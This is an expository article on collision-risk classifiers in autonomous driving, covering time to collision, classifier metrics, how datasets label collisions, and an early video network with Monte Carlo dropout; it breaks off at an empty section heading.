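# Collision-risk classifiers in autonomous driving and their limits for vehicle control

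## Background: collision risk, classifiers and vehicle control

A collision-risk classifier is a model trained on examples to turn a vehicle's sensor data into a score between 0 and 1 for whether the vehicle will be in a collision within a set time, usually a few seconds. A high score can trigger a warning or the brakes, or feed into software that drives the car. Research on these classifiers belongs to road safety as much as to machine learning. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) opens with the World Health Organization's estimate of about 1.19 million road deaths a year. Carmakers sold collision warnings long before such models existed. The early systems applied a simple formula to distance and speed, and the learned models are mostly meant to address that formula's weaknesses.

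### From the sensors to the brakes

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 30 m behind a van doing 10 m/s. The car is the ego vehicle, the one that carries the sensors and whose risk is being assessed. Its cameras record images and its radar measures distances and speeds; some cars also have lidar, a laser scanner that produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Perception software converts the sensor data into a list of objects, including the van, with their widths, distances and lanes. A tracker matches the van in the current image to the van in the previous one, which gives its speed. Prediction software then estimates the van's motion over the next few seconds, a planner chooses a path and speed for the ego vehicle, and a controller converts these into a steering angle and brake pressure. The car's movement changes what the sensors detect, and the cycle repeats, typically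 ten times a second or more. Some newer systems combine several of these steps in one neural network, but they still take in sensor data and output steering and braking.

Some collision-risk classifiers work on raw video, and others on a list of tracked objects. Either way, the classifier outputs one number at each moment, which affects driving only when a person or other software responds to it.

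### Driver assistance and automated driving

Which of the two reacts depends on who is driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the usual six-level scale in its current standard, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 the human does everything. At Levels 1 and 2 the car steers, controls its speed or does both for long stretches, and the human supervises. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the complete driving task while it is switched on, although at Level 3 it may still ask the human to take over. A summary chart by SAE (2022) puts the main division between Levels 2 and 3. The person in the driver's seat is driving at Levels 0 to 2, "even if your feet are off the pedals", but not at Level 3 or above.

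SAE does not classify collision warnings or automatic emergency braking as driving automation on this scale, because they alert the driver or intervene briefly without changing the driver's role. A Level 4 vehicle may well have the same functions, but SAE treats crash avoidance in that vehicle as part of the driving system's own task.

A car's capabilities are a poor guide to whether it counts as driver assistance or automated driving. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz is bringing a point-to-point system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, to early users in some Californian cities in December 2026, but that the system is still driver assistance. The robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, are the usual example of Level 4, as in Božović's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (2026). According to UN News' *New global rules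 clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems in June 2026, with shared safety requirements and a shared validation method.

When a collision-risk classifier raises an alarm in an assisted car, the human driver looks up, sees the hazard, and decides whether to brake or swerve, but a driverless car has no one to do this.

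### Time to collision

The simple formula behind the older warnings is time to collision: the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed. In symbols, with gap $d$ and closing speed $\Delta v$,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{\Delta v}.$$

The ego vehicle above is 30 m behind the van and gains on it at 20 − 10 = 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. The formula makes sense only while the gap is shrinking. *hia-gat* (2026), a study of conflicts on freeways, computes time to collision only for two vehicles in the same lane that are closing at more than half a foot per second, which excludes pairs that are barely moving relative to each other. A warning system also needs a cut-off below which it warns the driver. Chitraranjan, Vipulananthan and Sritharan (2025) reviewed 31 camera-based designs in *Vision-Based Collision Warning Systems with Deep Learning*, and two of those that used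 time to collision warned at about 3 seconds.

The formula assumes that both vehicles keep their current speed and direction. Suppose the van starts braking at 5 m/s² at the moment of measurement. It stops after 2 seconds, having travelled 10 m. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed, it covers 40 m in those 2 seconds and hits the van just as it stops, whereas the formula gave 3 seconds. Li and colleagues point out that such extrapolations become unreliable once road users accelerate, steer or react to one another, which they do constantly in traffic.

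When a car follows 5 m behind another at the same motorway speed, the closing speed is zero, so there is no finite time to collision. An alarm based on time to collision would not sound, even though light braking by the car in front would be enough to cause a crash. Chitraranjan and colleagues use this case to argue for combining several measures. Distance alone is not enough either, because a distance threshold would constantly trigger alarms in slow queues, where cars are close together but safe.

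Two situations with the same time to collision can also require different amounts of braking. A gap of 90 m closing at 30 m/s gives 3 seconds, the same as the van. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, the constant deceleration needed to avoid a collision is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. This is about 1.7 m/s² for the van, which is gentle braking, and 5 m/s² for the faster case, which is hard braking on a dry road and may be more than a wet road allows. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, says that time to collision has to be interpreted in light of what the vehicle is able to do. It also lists required deceleration as a separate measure.

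Time to collision is even harder to apply to crossing traffic. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* defines it generally as the time until two road users first touch on their predicted paths, or infinity if they never do. If the prediction assumes constant speed, a car waiting at a side road never moves, so the time to collision is infinite until it pulls out. The value is also infinite when two cars are predicted to miss each other narrowly, so it does not distinguish them from cars that are far apart. The review finds the measure's validity "greatly reduced" at intersections under most ways of predicting motion. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the fact that time to collision treats danger as closing along a line, while vehicles avoid each other in two dimensions.

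Measurement adds further errors, and *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at signalled intersections, warns that small errors in position can change the result substantially. Suppose the software calculates the van's closing speed from two distance readings a tenth of a second apart. The true change in distance is 1 m, so an error of half a metre in one reading changes the calculated speed from 10 m/s to 5 or 15 m/s, and the time from 3 seconds to roughly 6 or 2. Real systems smooth over more readings, which adds some delay.

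Finally, the formula uses only the gap and the closing speed, so it leaves out much of what a good driver relies on, such as front wheels already turned towards the road, a pedestrian looking at a phone, or brake lights two cars ahead. All of these are visible in a camera image.

Engineers have addressed some of these faults with more formulas. Post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, suits crossings but can't be known until both have passed. Another approach is to learn from recorded driving what danger looks like. One method trains a model to predict where everyone will go and then checks the predictions for overlap. Li and colleagues object that developers usually train such predictors to be accurate on average, whereas collisions are among the rare cases. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *Learning collision risk proactively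 from naturalistic driving data at scale*, instead trained a model on everyday driving to learn how much space road users normally keep in a given situation, and treated unusually tight gaps as risky. This method needs no recorded crashes, but an unusual arrangement of vehicles can be safe and a common one dangerous. A collision-risk classifier learns directly from examples that did and did not end in a collision.

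### Binary classifiers and their scores

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes. Its training data are examples with labels, here perhaps short video clips marked 1 if a collision followed within the set time and 0 if none did. The model contains a large number of adjustable values, called weights, and turns each clip into a score $p$ between 0 and 1. Training compares the score with the label by a penalty called cross-entropy, which for one clip with label $y$ is

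$$-\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

For a clip that ended in a collision, only the first term remains. The penalty is then about 0.11 for a score of 0.9, 2.30 for a score of 0.1, and 4.61 for a score of 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. An optimiser adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average penalty. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the penalty is lowest when each score equals the true probability of a collision given the sensor data. Li and colleagues write this probability as $P(C=1 \mid o)$, where $o$ is the observation and $C$ is 1 if a collision occurs. Real data are far from unlimited. Even the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded ordinary drivers over millions of miles, contains few crashes and near-crashes.

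To get a decision from the score, someone has to choose a threshold. Say the alarm sounds at 0.5 and above, and a test set has 1,000 clips, 50 of which end in a collision. An imaginary classifier might do this:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Collision followed (50 clips) | 40 hits | 10 misses |
| No collision (950 clips) | 60 false alarms | 890 correctly silent |

Precision is the share of alarms that were right, 40 out of 100, or 0.40. Recall is the share of collisions that set off an alarm, 40 out of 50, or 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless clips that set off an alarm, 60 out of 950, or about 0.06. Accuracy, the share of all clips that the classifier got right, is 93%, but this figure is misleading because a device that never sounds an alarm would reach 95% on the same clips.

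The Matthews correlation coefficient avoids that trap by using all four cells at once. With $H$ hits, $M$ misses, $F$ false alarms and $S$ correct silences, it is

$$\frac{H\,S - F\,M}{\sqrt{(H+F)(H+M)(S+F)(S+M)}}.$$

It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect classifier. The example scores 0.54, and the silent device scores 0 by convention.

These figures all change with the threshold. Lowering it raises recall or leaves it unchanged, usually with more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it summarizes the classifier's performance without fixing a threshold. This area is the probability that a randomly picked collision clip scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Average precision summarizes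 precision and recall by averaging the precision over the thresholds at which the classifier flags each additional collision clip. Guessing gives an average precision of about the share of collisions in the data, 0.05 here. If the test set held ten times as many harmless clips of the same kind, the area under the ROC curve would stay the same but average precision would drop, so two published values of average precision are hard to compare unless the test sets have a similar share of collisions.

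The area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though the original and halved scores cannot both be correct probabilities. Li and colleagues regard the order as sufficient for warnings, where a more dangerous moment should get a higher score, whatever the number. Calibration is a separate property: in a calibrated classifier, a score of 0.1 means that one in ten such moments leads to a collision. This matters more once the score has to be weighed against the disadvantages of braking.

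Chitraranjan and colleagues reviewed 31 camera-based systems for predicting collisions. Sixteen computed a measure such as distance or time to collision, and only three of those came with a quantitative test of their collision predictions. The other 15 used a trained network to estimate the probability of a collision directly. The reviewers judged the testing of most systems in both groups inadequate, either because there were no quantitative experiments or because the datasets were biased.

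### Policies, continuous control and two kinds of test

A policy is a rule, learned or written by hand, that maps the vehicle's observations to an action. "Brake fully if the score exceeds 0.9" is a policy with two possible actions. Ordinary driving requires continuous control, in which the policy sets steering, braking and acceleration many times a second, each to any value within a range.

A hand-written policy for following the van could set the acceleration to 0.05 times the difference between the actual and the desired gap, minus 0.25 times the closing speed. With a desired gap of 40 m, an actual gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the acceleration is −0.5 − 2.5 = −3 m/s², which is firm braking. A tenth of a second later, the gap and the closing speed have shrunk slightly, so the rule gives a slightly different acceleration. Learned policies replace the formula with a neural network.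 Developers train it to copy recorded human drivers (imitation learning), or let it try actions in a simulator and reward good outcomes (reinforcement learning). Either way, the policy outputs an action, whereas a classifier outputs a score.

Such software can be tested in an open or closed loop. An open-loop test runs it on recorded drives and compares its output with what happened. This is cheap and repeatable, and researchers normally obtain the classifier metrics above this way, but the software's output cannot change the recording. In a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a track, the output changes what happens next, so if the software brakes late, the van is closer in the next image.

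Open-loop tests can hide small errors that build up when a policy controls the car. Suppose a policy holds the car half a degree off the direction of the lane. In an open-loop test, each new frame comes from the human driver's correct position, so the error stays at half a degree. In a closed loop at 20 m/s, the car drifts about 17 cm sideways every second, and within ten seconds it is partly in the next lane, perhaps in a situation absent from the training data. Closed-loop tests have weaknesses too. Simulated drivers may not react as real ones do, and Chitraranjan and colleagues caution that results from controlled tests, such as consumer safety tests of new cars, may not carry over to ordinary roads with their weather and blocked views.

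The loop also affects warnings. If an alarm prevents a crash by making the driver brake, the recording shows an alarm with no collision after it, which a careless analyst would count as a false alarm.

A collision-risk classifier may have high recall and few false alarms on recorded clips, but the car still needs a steering angle and a brake pressure every tenth of a second. To what extent does an accurate collision prediction determine how far to steer or how hard to brake? Where it leaves the choice open, what must be added before a controller can use it?

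## What counts as a collision: labels, time horizons and viewpoint

A collision-risk classifier learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, so the meaning of its risk score depends on the rule used to label them. Researchers use at least four such rules. Depending on the rule, a score of 0.8 may mean that the ego vehicle will probably hit something, or that two cars in view will probably come closer to each other than a set threshold.

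### Four rules for labelling

*VZCrash* (Bianconcini, Piñeiro Monteagudo and colleagues, 2026) counts only actual crashes. Its dataset holds motion-sensor records of more than 31,000 crashes, from dashcams in American commercial vehicles. An event is a crash if the ego vehicle makes unintentional contact with anything outside it, such as another vehicle, an animal or a barrier, regardless of fault. Accidentally leaving the road also counts. Near-collisions, which the ego vehicle escapes only by a rapid evasive manoeuvre, are labelled 0, as are potholes and the jolt of coupling a trailer, which can produce similar sensor readings.

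Nexar, a dashcam company, labels near-collisions as positive examples (1). *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) defines a collision as an accident between the ego vehicle and a third party, and a near-collision as a "close call" between them. The paper gives no distance or braking rate at which a close call begins, so the people watching the clips have to judge what counts as one.

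The freeway study *hia-gat* labels conflicts by formula rather than by judgement. It counts a conflict whenever time to collision or post-encroachment time falls below a chosen threshold, even if no vehicle brakes or touches another. To compute post-encroachment time, the software divides the road into cells 5 feet long. When a vehicle changes lane and stays in the new lane for at least a second, the software calculates the time between another vehicle leaving each cell and this one entering it, and keeps the smallest value. If a lorry's rear leaves a cell at 10.0 s and the lane-changing vehicle's front enters it at 11.2 s, the post-encroachment time for that cell is 1.2 s.

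The fourth rule applies the label to a planned path. *BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) takes 100 collisions and near-collisions from Nexar's test data and reconstructs how everyone moved. It cuts each clip at the last moment when the driver could still have avoided the event, has a driving system plan a path from there, and replays that plan for 4 seconds against the recorded movements of the other road users. The plan fails if the ego vehicle comes within 0.3 m of any of them, strays more than 2.5 m sideways from the recorded path, or needs braking harder than 8.8 m/s². The last two limits prevent a plan from passing by using an unrealistic manoeuvre. The other road users do not react to the plan, so it can fail by hitting a car whose driver would in reality have slowed down.

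Under this rule, one scene can have both labels. Braking at a constant 6 m/s² avoids the collision in 98 of the 100 incidents. The human driver's actual path passes in about 45% of the incidents scored for it, because some of those incidents were near-collisions. Under Nexar's rule, all 100 incidents are positives.

### The Nexar dataset

The public Nexar dataset contains 1,500 road-facing clips of about 40 seconds each, at roughly 30 frames per second. Half are positive, with 400 collisions and 350 near-collisions. The other 750 show normal driving. The cameras save a clip when their motion sensor registers hard braking or sudden acceleration, and annotators reviewed hundreds of thousands of these clips. The normal clips are therefore not a random sample of ordinary driving. If a driver avoided a hazard early by slowing gently, the camera would not have saved a clip.

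Moura and colleagues kept a positive clip only if the event was visible, involved cars or trucks, and threatened the front of the ego vehicle. They left out pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles, animals and stationary objects. These exclusions affect models trained on the data. In *BADAS*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the public clips and found that it missed more events involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than events involving cars, and many more involving animals.

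Ten annotators marked an event time and an alert time in each positive clip. The event time is the median of their ten marks. The alert time is meant to be the earliest moment at which an attentive person can recognise the danger. Because people disagree about that moment, Moura and colleagues used the second-latest of the ten marks, which leaves a shorter interval than the median would and one on which more annotators agree. For example, if the annotators put the alert at 3.0, 2.8, 2.5, 2.2, 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 seconds before the event, the median is 1.9 s but the second-latest mark is 1.2 s. The interval from alert to event averages 1.6 s and never exceeds 4.5 s. In some clips it lasts only a few frames, well short of the 0.7 s that Moura and colleagues give as the minimum human reaction time.

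For the accompanying competition, the organisers cut 568 further videos into 1,344 test clips of about 10 seconds. The positive clips end 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 s before the event, so they never include the impact. Each competing model gives every clip a score, and the organisers compute average precision separately for the three lead times and take the mean. They made the 1.0 s and 1.5 s clips only where the alert came before the cut. The most sudden events therefore appear only at 0.5 s, and a model's results at the three lead times come from somewhat different sets of events.

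Half of the test clips are positive, so random guessing scores an average precision of about 0.5. Crashes are much rarer in real traffic. Bianconcini and colleagues collected 735,000 harsh driving events from about 123,000 vehicles over 48 hours and found 143 crashes, about one in 5,100 events. The average precision of their best crash detector fell from 97.5% on their own test set, where about one event in six is a crash, to around 86% on the 48-hour data.

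### Crashes that do not involve the ego vehicle

Many older dashcam datasets count any accident in view. *BADAS* (Goldshmidt et al.) re-examined the test sets of three of them, DAD, DoTA and DADA-2000, to check whether the vehicle with the camera was involved in each accident.

| Test set | Ego vehicle involved | Ego vehicle not involved | Share not involved | Dropped: collision within 2 s of the clip's start |
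|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 13 | 150 | 92.0% | 2 |
| DoTA | 327 | 255 | 43.8% | 16 |
| DADA-2000 | 75 | 51 | 40.5% | 2 |

Only 20 clips had too little warning time. Viewpoint was a major problem, because more than half of the remaining accidents did not involve the car carrying the camera. DoTA and DADA-2000 also had no negative clips, so they could not be used to measure false alarms. Goldshmidt and colleagues made 78 negative clips from the first four seconds of videos in which the danger appeared late.

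They then ran two older open-source models, UString and DSTA, on the ego-vehicle accidents alone. On DoTA, the models reached an average precision of 0.90 and 0.92, close to the 0.89 that guessing would give because 327 of the 367 clips are positive. On DAD, both scored 0.06, against 0.04 for guessing. On Nexar's own test clips, they scored 0.48 and 0.53, against 0.50 for guessing. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.48 and 0.61 on all three datasets, so the two models were close to useless for predicting whether the ego vehicle would be in a collision.

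Nexar drew up the new labels, built the competing model and produced its training data. The comparison favours Nexar's model because Nexar trained it on the same definition of a collision that the test uses. UString and DSTA come from research on spotting any accident in view, so their low scores are better evidence against the old labels than against the networks. The counts in the table are easier to trust because Nexar has published the annotations, so anyone can check them against the videos.

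DAD is now too small to rank models. Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond the Beep* that with 13 positives, a single missed detection has an outsized effect. BADAS-1.0's average precision on DAD is 0.94 in the *BADAS* paper but 0.885 in the comparison that Goldshmidt and colleagues published with BADAS-3.0.

### Forecasting and detection

A forecast predicts a collision using only information from before it happens. Detection recognises a collision that is happening or has happened, which is useful for calling an ambulance but too late to steer away. Datasets and tests often mix the two. In *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, Zhou (2026) compared Nexar's data with nine other public dashcam datasets and concluded that most of the others are suited to recognising an accident once it is visible. Zhou works at the University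 of Sydney, not at Nexar.

The older datasets also mark the start of an accident at different moments. *NSF-HRPT* (2026) reports that DAD confines its accidents to the final 10 frames, or half second, of each five-second clip. DoTA's annotators marked the moment when an accident seemed inevitable, and DADA-2000's marked the first appearance of the other vehicle. Moura and colleagues object that inevitability is subjective and that first appearance is too early, since a car can be in view for a long time before it does anything dangerous.

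Common scoring methods can also mislead. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) describes a standard test that takes its positives at 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0 seconds before the accident. The last of these is the moment of impact, so part of the score measures detection rather than anticipation. Another common measure, mean time-to-accident, gives credit for early alarms, even false ones. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (2025) points out that a model that raises a false alarm on a harmless stretch of road gets credit for all the seconds until an unrelated crash. That paper counts any alarm before the first visible sign of trouble as false. On Nexar's test clips, which are about 10 seconds long, UString and DSTA had mean times-to-accident of 9.1 and 9.8 seconds, so they typically raised the alarm almost from the first frame.

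A developer can avoid this by making the moment of warning the target. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) does so with Nexar videos. The model may warn only once per video and should do so as soon as the risk can be reliably identified. Developers who keep a yes-or-no label still have to decide how long before the event it should switch to yes. Goldshmidt and colleagues tried several intervals for BADAS. Lengthening the interval from 1 to 2 seconds raised recall from 0.90 to 0.96, lowered precision from 0.79 to 0.74, and moved the average alarm 1.5 seconds earlier.

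A classifier can score highly just by detecting collisions that are already happening. Shevtekar, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *MotoSafety*, recorded 51 motorcyclists on a simulator, each riding the same 4.8 km route three times under different time pressure. They split the recordings into 960 ms windows that overlapped by half, and labelled a window 1 if a collision occurred within it. Their model reached 95% accuracy and an area under the ROC curve of 0.993. But positive windows can include the impact, the slide and the aftermath, and Shevtekar and colleagues describe the task as "same-window" detection, not a forecast with a fixed lead time.

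The labelling rule even penalises forecasting. A window that ends a tenth of a second before the impact contains no collision and is labelled 0, so a model that detected the danger in it would be scored as wrong. Positive windows are also oddly common, making up 21% of the 129,209 windows, or about 177 per ride. A momentary impact falls into only two overlapping windows, so either the riders crashed dozens of times per ride or much of the positive class consists of sliding and the aftermath of crashes.

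Turning this into a forecast would mean discarding every window that overlaps a collision and labelling each remaining window by whether a collision begins within a set time afterwards. Shevtekar and colleagues describe this procedure but leave it for later work. They also trained a second model that predicts quantities such as speed and lean angle up to 7.2 seconds ahead, but it does not predict collisions.

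### Nine thresholds on the same traffic

Threshold labels avoid disputes between annotators, but someone still has to choose the threshold. *hia-gat* uses 45 minutes of recorded rush-hour traffic from each of two Californian freeways and labels every frame under nine settings. In the table, TTC is time to collision and PET is post-encroachment time.

| A frame is risky if | Risky frames, I-80 | Risky frames, US-101 | Best type of model |
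|---|---|---|---|
| TTC < 0.5 s | 13.9% | 5.6% | decision trees |
| TTC < 1.0 s | 33.5% | 13.7% | decision trees |
| TTC < 1.5 s | 55.2% | 27.4% | decision trees |
| PET < 1.0 s | 4.6% | 3.5% | graph network |
| PET < 1.5 s | 5.9% | 4.2% | graph network |
| PET < 2.0 s | 6.3% | 4.4% | graph network |
| TTC < 0.5 s or PET < 1.0 s | 17.7% | 8.9% | decision trees |
| TTC < 1.0 s or PET < 1.5 s | 37.1% | 17.3% | decision trees |
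| TTC < 1.5 s or PET < 2.0 s | 57.5% | 30.3% | decision trees |

On I-80, the same traffic is labelled risky 4.6% or 57.5% of the time, depending on the setting. The method with the highest area under the ROC curve also changes with the setting. The decision-tree models use summary figures for the whole frame, such as the highest closing speed, which are enough to find rear-end conflicts. A lane-change conflict depends on which car is beside which, and the summaries lose that information. A graph network keeps it by representing each vehicle as a point linked to its neighbours. The study's own graph network has the highest average over the nine settings on both roads, but it comes first in only one of the 18 combinations of road and setting. A developer who reported only one setting could make almost any of these models look like the right choice.

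A stricter threshold does not reliably identify the more dangerous moments, because the braking required also depends on the closing speed. At a time to collision of 0.5 s, the required deceleration in m/s² equals the closing speed in m/s. The ego vehicle approaching the van at 10 m/s would therefore need 10 m/s², which exceeds the 8.8 m/s² limit in BADAS-3.0's test, so braking alone would come too late. Two cars closing at 1 m/s in a traffic jam would need only 1 m/s², which is light braking. Both cases get the same label under the strictest time-to-collision setting. Such slow approaches are likely to be common in the I-80 recording, which comes from evening congestion.

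The labels also describe the whole scene. A frame is labelled risky if any pair of vehicles in it meets the condition, and the average frame contains around 150 vehicles.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the ego vehicle is closing on the van at 10 m/s when the ego driver looks up, swerves out of the lane 12 m short of the van, and clears its corner by half a metre. The label is 0 under the rule in *VZCrash*, because the vehicles never touched, but 1 under Nexar's. The time to collision was 1.2 s when the ego vehicle left the lane, so *hia-gat*'s labels give a rear-end conflict at a threshold of 1.5 s but not at 1.0 s. The overlap rule gives the driver's actual path a 0, because half a metre is more than 0.3 m, and gives the path straight ahead at constant speed a 1.

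A label of 0 is right for a service that calls an ambulance after a crash, but it is a poor label for a warning system, because this driver badly needed a warning and a 0 would mark the scene as safe when the swerve prevented a crash. Another reason Goldshmidt and colleagues give for including near-collisions in BADAS is that they are much more common than collisions and so supply more examples of danger. Including them changes what the score means. The *BADAS* paper writes the model's output as the probability that the ego vehicle will be in a collision, but a model trained on these labels estimates the chance of a collision or a near-collision, and almost half of the positives in the public data are near-collisions. Nexar's later annotations, described in *Beyond the Beep*, have separate categories for collisions, near-collisions and hard braking, so a developer with access to them could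 train on either definition.

When two cars collide in the next lane and the ego vehicle drives past untouched, DAD, DoTA and DADA-2000 in their original form count this as a positive, while Nexar and *VZCrash* do not count it as a collision for the ego vehicle. The *BADAS* paper argues that an alarm for an accident two lanes away is a false alarm. This is convincing for a system that brakes hard, but less convincing for one that only has to drive carefully, because a damaged car may spin across the lane markings and a good driver would slow down and leave room. The overlap rule handles that possibility better than a fixed decision about whose accident it is, because it gives the ego vehicle's path a 1 if the wreck slides across it and a 0 if the wreck stays in its own lane.

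*hia-gat* labels the frames before an impact as risky if the two cars were closing on each other fast enough, regardless of lane. This suits operators in a traffic control room, who need to know that something is going wrong on their stretch of freeway. It is of little use for steering the ego vehicle, because the label is the same whether the two cars are directly ahead of it or far behind it.

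## How a network turns sensor data into a risk score

A two-second video clip of 16 colour frames, each 256 by 256 pixels, contains about three million numbers, and a collision-risk classifier reduces them to one. The early layers of the network compute features, which are numbers that respond to patterns such as an edge, a wheel or a lit brake light. The network also has to combine features from different frames, because a single image shows where the van is but not whether it is getting closer. The last layers pool all the features into one number $z$, called a logit, and a fixed function turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

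$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of 2 gives about 0.88. The network learns its features, rather than having them programmed, as training adjusts all the layers together to reduce the cross-entropy penalty.

Video from a single camera contains more information about timing than one might expect. The width $w$ of the van's image is inversely proportional to the gap $d$, so $w = k/d$ for some constant $k$. If the gap closes at speed $\Delta v$, the image widens at the rate $k\,\Delta v/d^2$, and therefore

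$$\frac{w}{dw/dt} = \frac{d}{\Delta v} = \text{TTC}.$$

A network can in principle estimate the time to collision from the growth of an object's image, without measuring distance or speed. A longer clip makes this easier because the image grows more over it. When the ego vehicle is 30 m behind the van and closing at 10 m/s, the van's image has widened by about 63% over the previous 1.9 seconds, but by only 7% over the previous 0.2 seconds.

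### A simulated intersection in 2017

Strickland, Fainekos and Ben Amor trained one of the earlier networks of this kind in *Deep Predictive Models for Collision Risk Assessment in Autonomous Driving* (2017). Despite the title, their stated goal was to predict collisions "in time to activate driver warning systems". They also suggested that driver assistance or an autonomous controller could use the more confident predictions.

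The network took five frames at 20 frames per second, so its input covered only 0.2 seconds of movement. The frames came from up to three cameras, one behind the windscreen and one on each wing mirror, angled 45 degrees outwards. A separate branch took the vehicle's state, such as its position, speed and acceleration, and the driver's commands, such as the commanded speed.

The images went through a convolutional LSTM. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across the image, so that a pattern gives the same response wherever it appears. An LSTM (long short-term memory) processes the frames in order and carries a memory from each frame to the next. In the convolutional version the memory is itself a map with the layout of an image. At frame $t$ the network updates the memory $C_t$ by

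$$C_t = F_t \odot C_{t-1} + I_t \odot \tanh\left(W_x * X_t + W_h * H_{t-1} + b\right),$$

where $X_t$ is the new input, $H_{t-1}$ is the layer's previous output, $W_x$, $W_h$ and $b$ are learned weights, $*$ is convolution and $\odot$ multiplies two maps point by point. The values in $F_t$ and $I_t$ lie between 0 and 1. They set how much of the old memory stays and how much new information enters, and the network computes them afresh at each frame. If a patch of the image showed a car one frame ago and shows empty road now, the memory still holds a trace of the car, which later layers can use as evidence of movement.

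Strickland and colleagues had no large collection of recorded crashes, so they simulated an ego vehicle and one other car at an intersection. The other car came from the right, from the left, head-on in the opposite lane, or head-on in the ego vehicle's own lane. The other car accelerated from a standstill at full torque. In the two crossing scenarios, the delay before the ego vehicle set off determined whether they collided. Cars in opposite lanes always missed each other, and cars in the same lane always collided. The software used at most the last five seconds before the collision or closest approach and labelled each five-frame window by how its episode ended.

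| Input | Accuracy | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Right mirror camera | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Dashcam | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Left mirror camera | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| All three cameras | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Three cameras and vehicle state | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Three cameras, vehicle state and commands | 0.82 | 0.65 |

These are averages over ten ways of splitting the data. The differences between the camera set-ups are statistically significant (p = 0.0003), and three cameras performed clearly better than one. Adding the vehicle's state and commands made no significant difference (p = 0.126). Even if the three sets of inputs were equally useful, differences at least this large would occur about one time in eight.

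This result surprised Strickland and colleagues, who suspected that they had added the extra data too simply. It is weak evidence that speed and commands don't matter. With all inputs, accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 across the ten splits, so only a large effect would have shown up. The ego vehicle's commands also differed mainly in when it set off, so the network had little to learn from them.

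The 0.82 is probably too high. Strickland and colleagues cut the simulations into overlapping windows and shuffled them before dividing them into training and test data, so the test windows came from the same episodes as the training windows. All windows from an episode have the same label, so a network that recognises the episode can give the right answer without judging the danger. Strickland and colleagues report only that the camera-only network's accuracy was above 0.68 on data that did not resemble the training data.

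### Monte Carlo dropout

Strickland and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty of each prediction, using Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout sets randomly chosen connections in the network to zero. Developers normally use it only during training, to stop the network from relying too heavily on a few connections, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on afterwards. The software runs the same clip through the network many times, removes a different random set of connections on each pass, and collects the scores. Strickland and colleagues used 200 or 1,000 passes and removed the same connections for all five frames within a pass. The method is based on a theoretical result by Yarin Gal that the passes approximate a Bayesian model, which averages over many plausible sets of weights.

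The scores formed three kinds of histogram. When a crossing car was clearly going to miss the ego vehicle, the scores were close together. When the cars were still far apart, the scores were spread widely around the middle of the range. With an oncoming car in the opposite lane, the scores at first formed two peaks, one towards "collision" and one towards "no collision", which merged as the car went past. A single pass would have given only one score in each case, without showing these differences in spread.

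It is tempting to treat the spread as a measure of danger. Let the scores from $T$ passes be $p_1, \dots, p_T$, with mean $\bar p$. The total uncertainty about whether a collision will happen then splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t(1-p_t) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)^2.$$

The average of $p_t(1-p_t)$ measures uncertainty about the traffic itself, and the average squared difference measures disagreement between passes. If every pass gives 0.5, the total of 0.25 comes entirely from the traffic, perhaps because the other driver may go or wait and nothing in the video shows which. If half the passes give 0.05 and half give 0.95, the mean and the total are the same, but about 0.20 of the total is disagreement. More training data might resolve that disagreement, but it would not reveal what an undecided driver will do.

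The spread does not measure risk in either case. A tight cluster of scores means serious danger if it is around 0.95 and almost none if it is around 0.02. A harmless scene can produce a wide spread just because the training data contained nothing like it. Strickland and colleagues propose passing on only those predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold, but in a car this could suppress the warning in the unusual scenes where a driver most needs it.

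The spread also depends on the share of connections removed, which the developer chooses. If none are removed, all passes agree, however strange the scene is. Even when some are removed, agreement is weak evidence that the score is right, because all the passes use weights learned from the same data and can share the same mistake. BADAS-2.0, a recent collision-risk classifier, needs 34 milliseconds per pass on a data-centre processor, according to Goldshmidt and colleagues. At that speed, 200 passes in a row would take nearly 7 seconds, so a car would have to run many of them in parallel.

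### Pretrained video models

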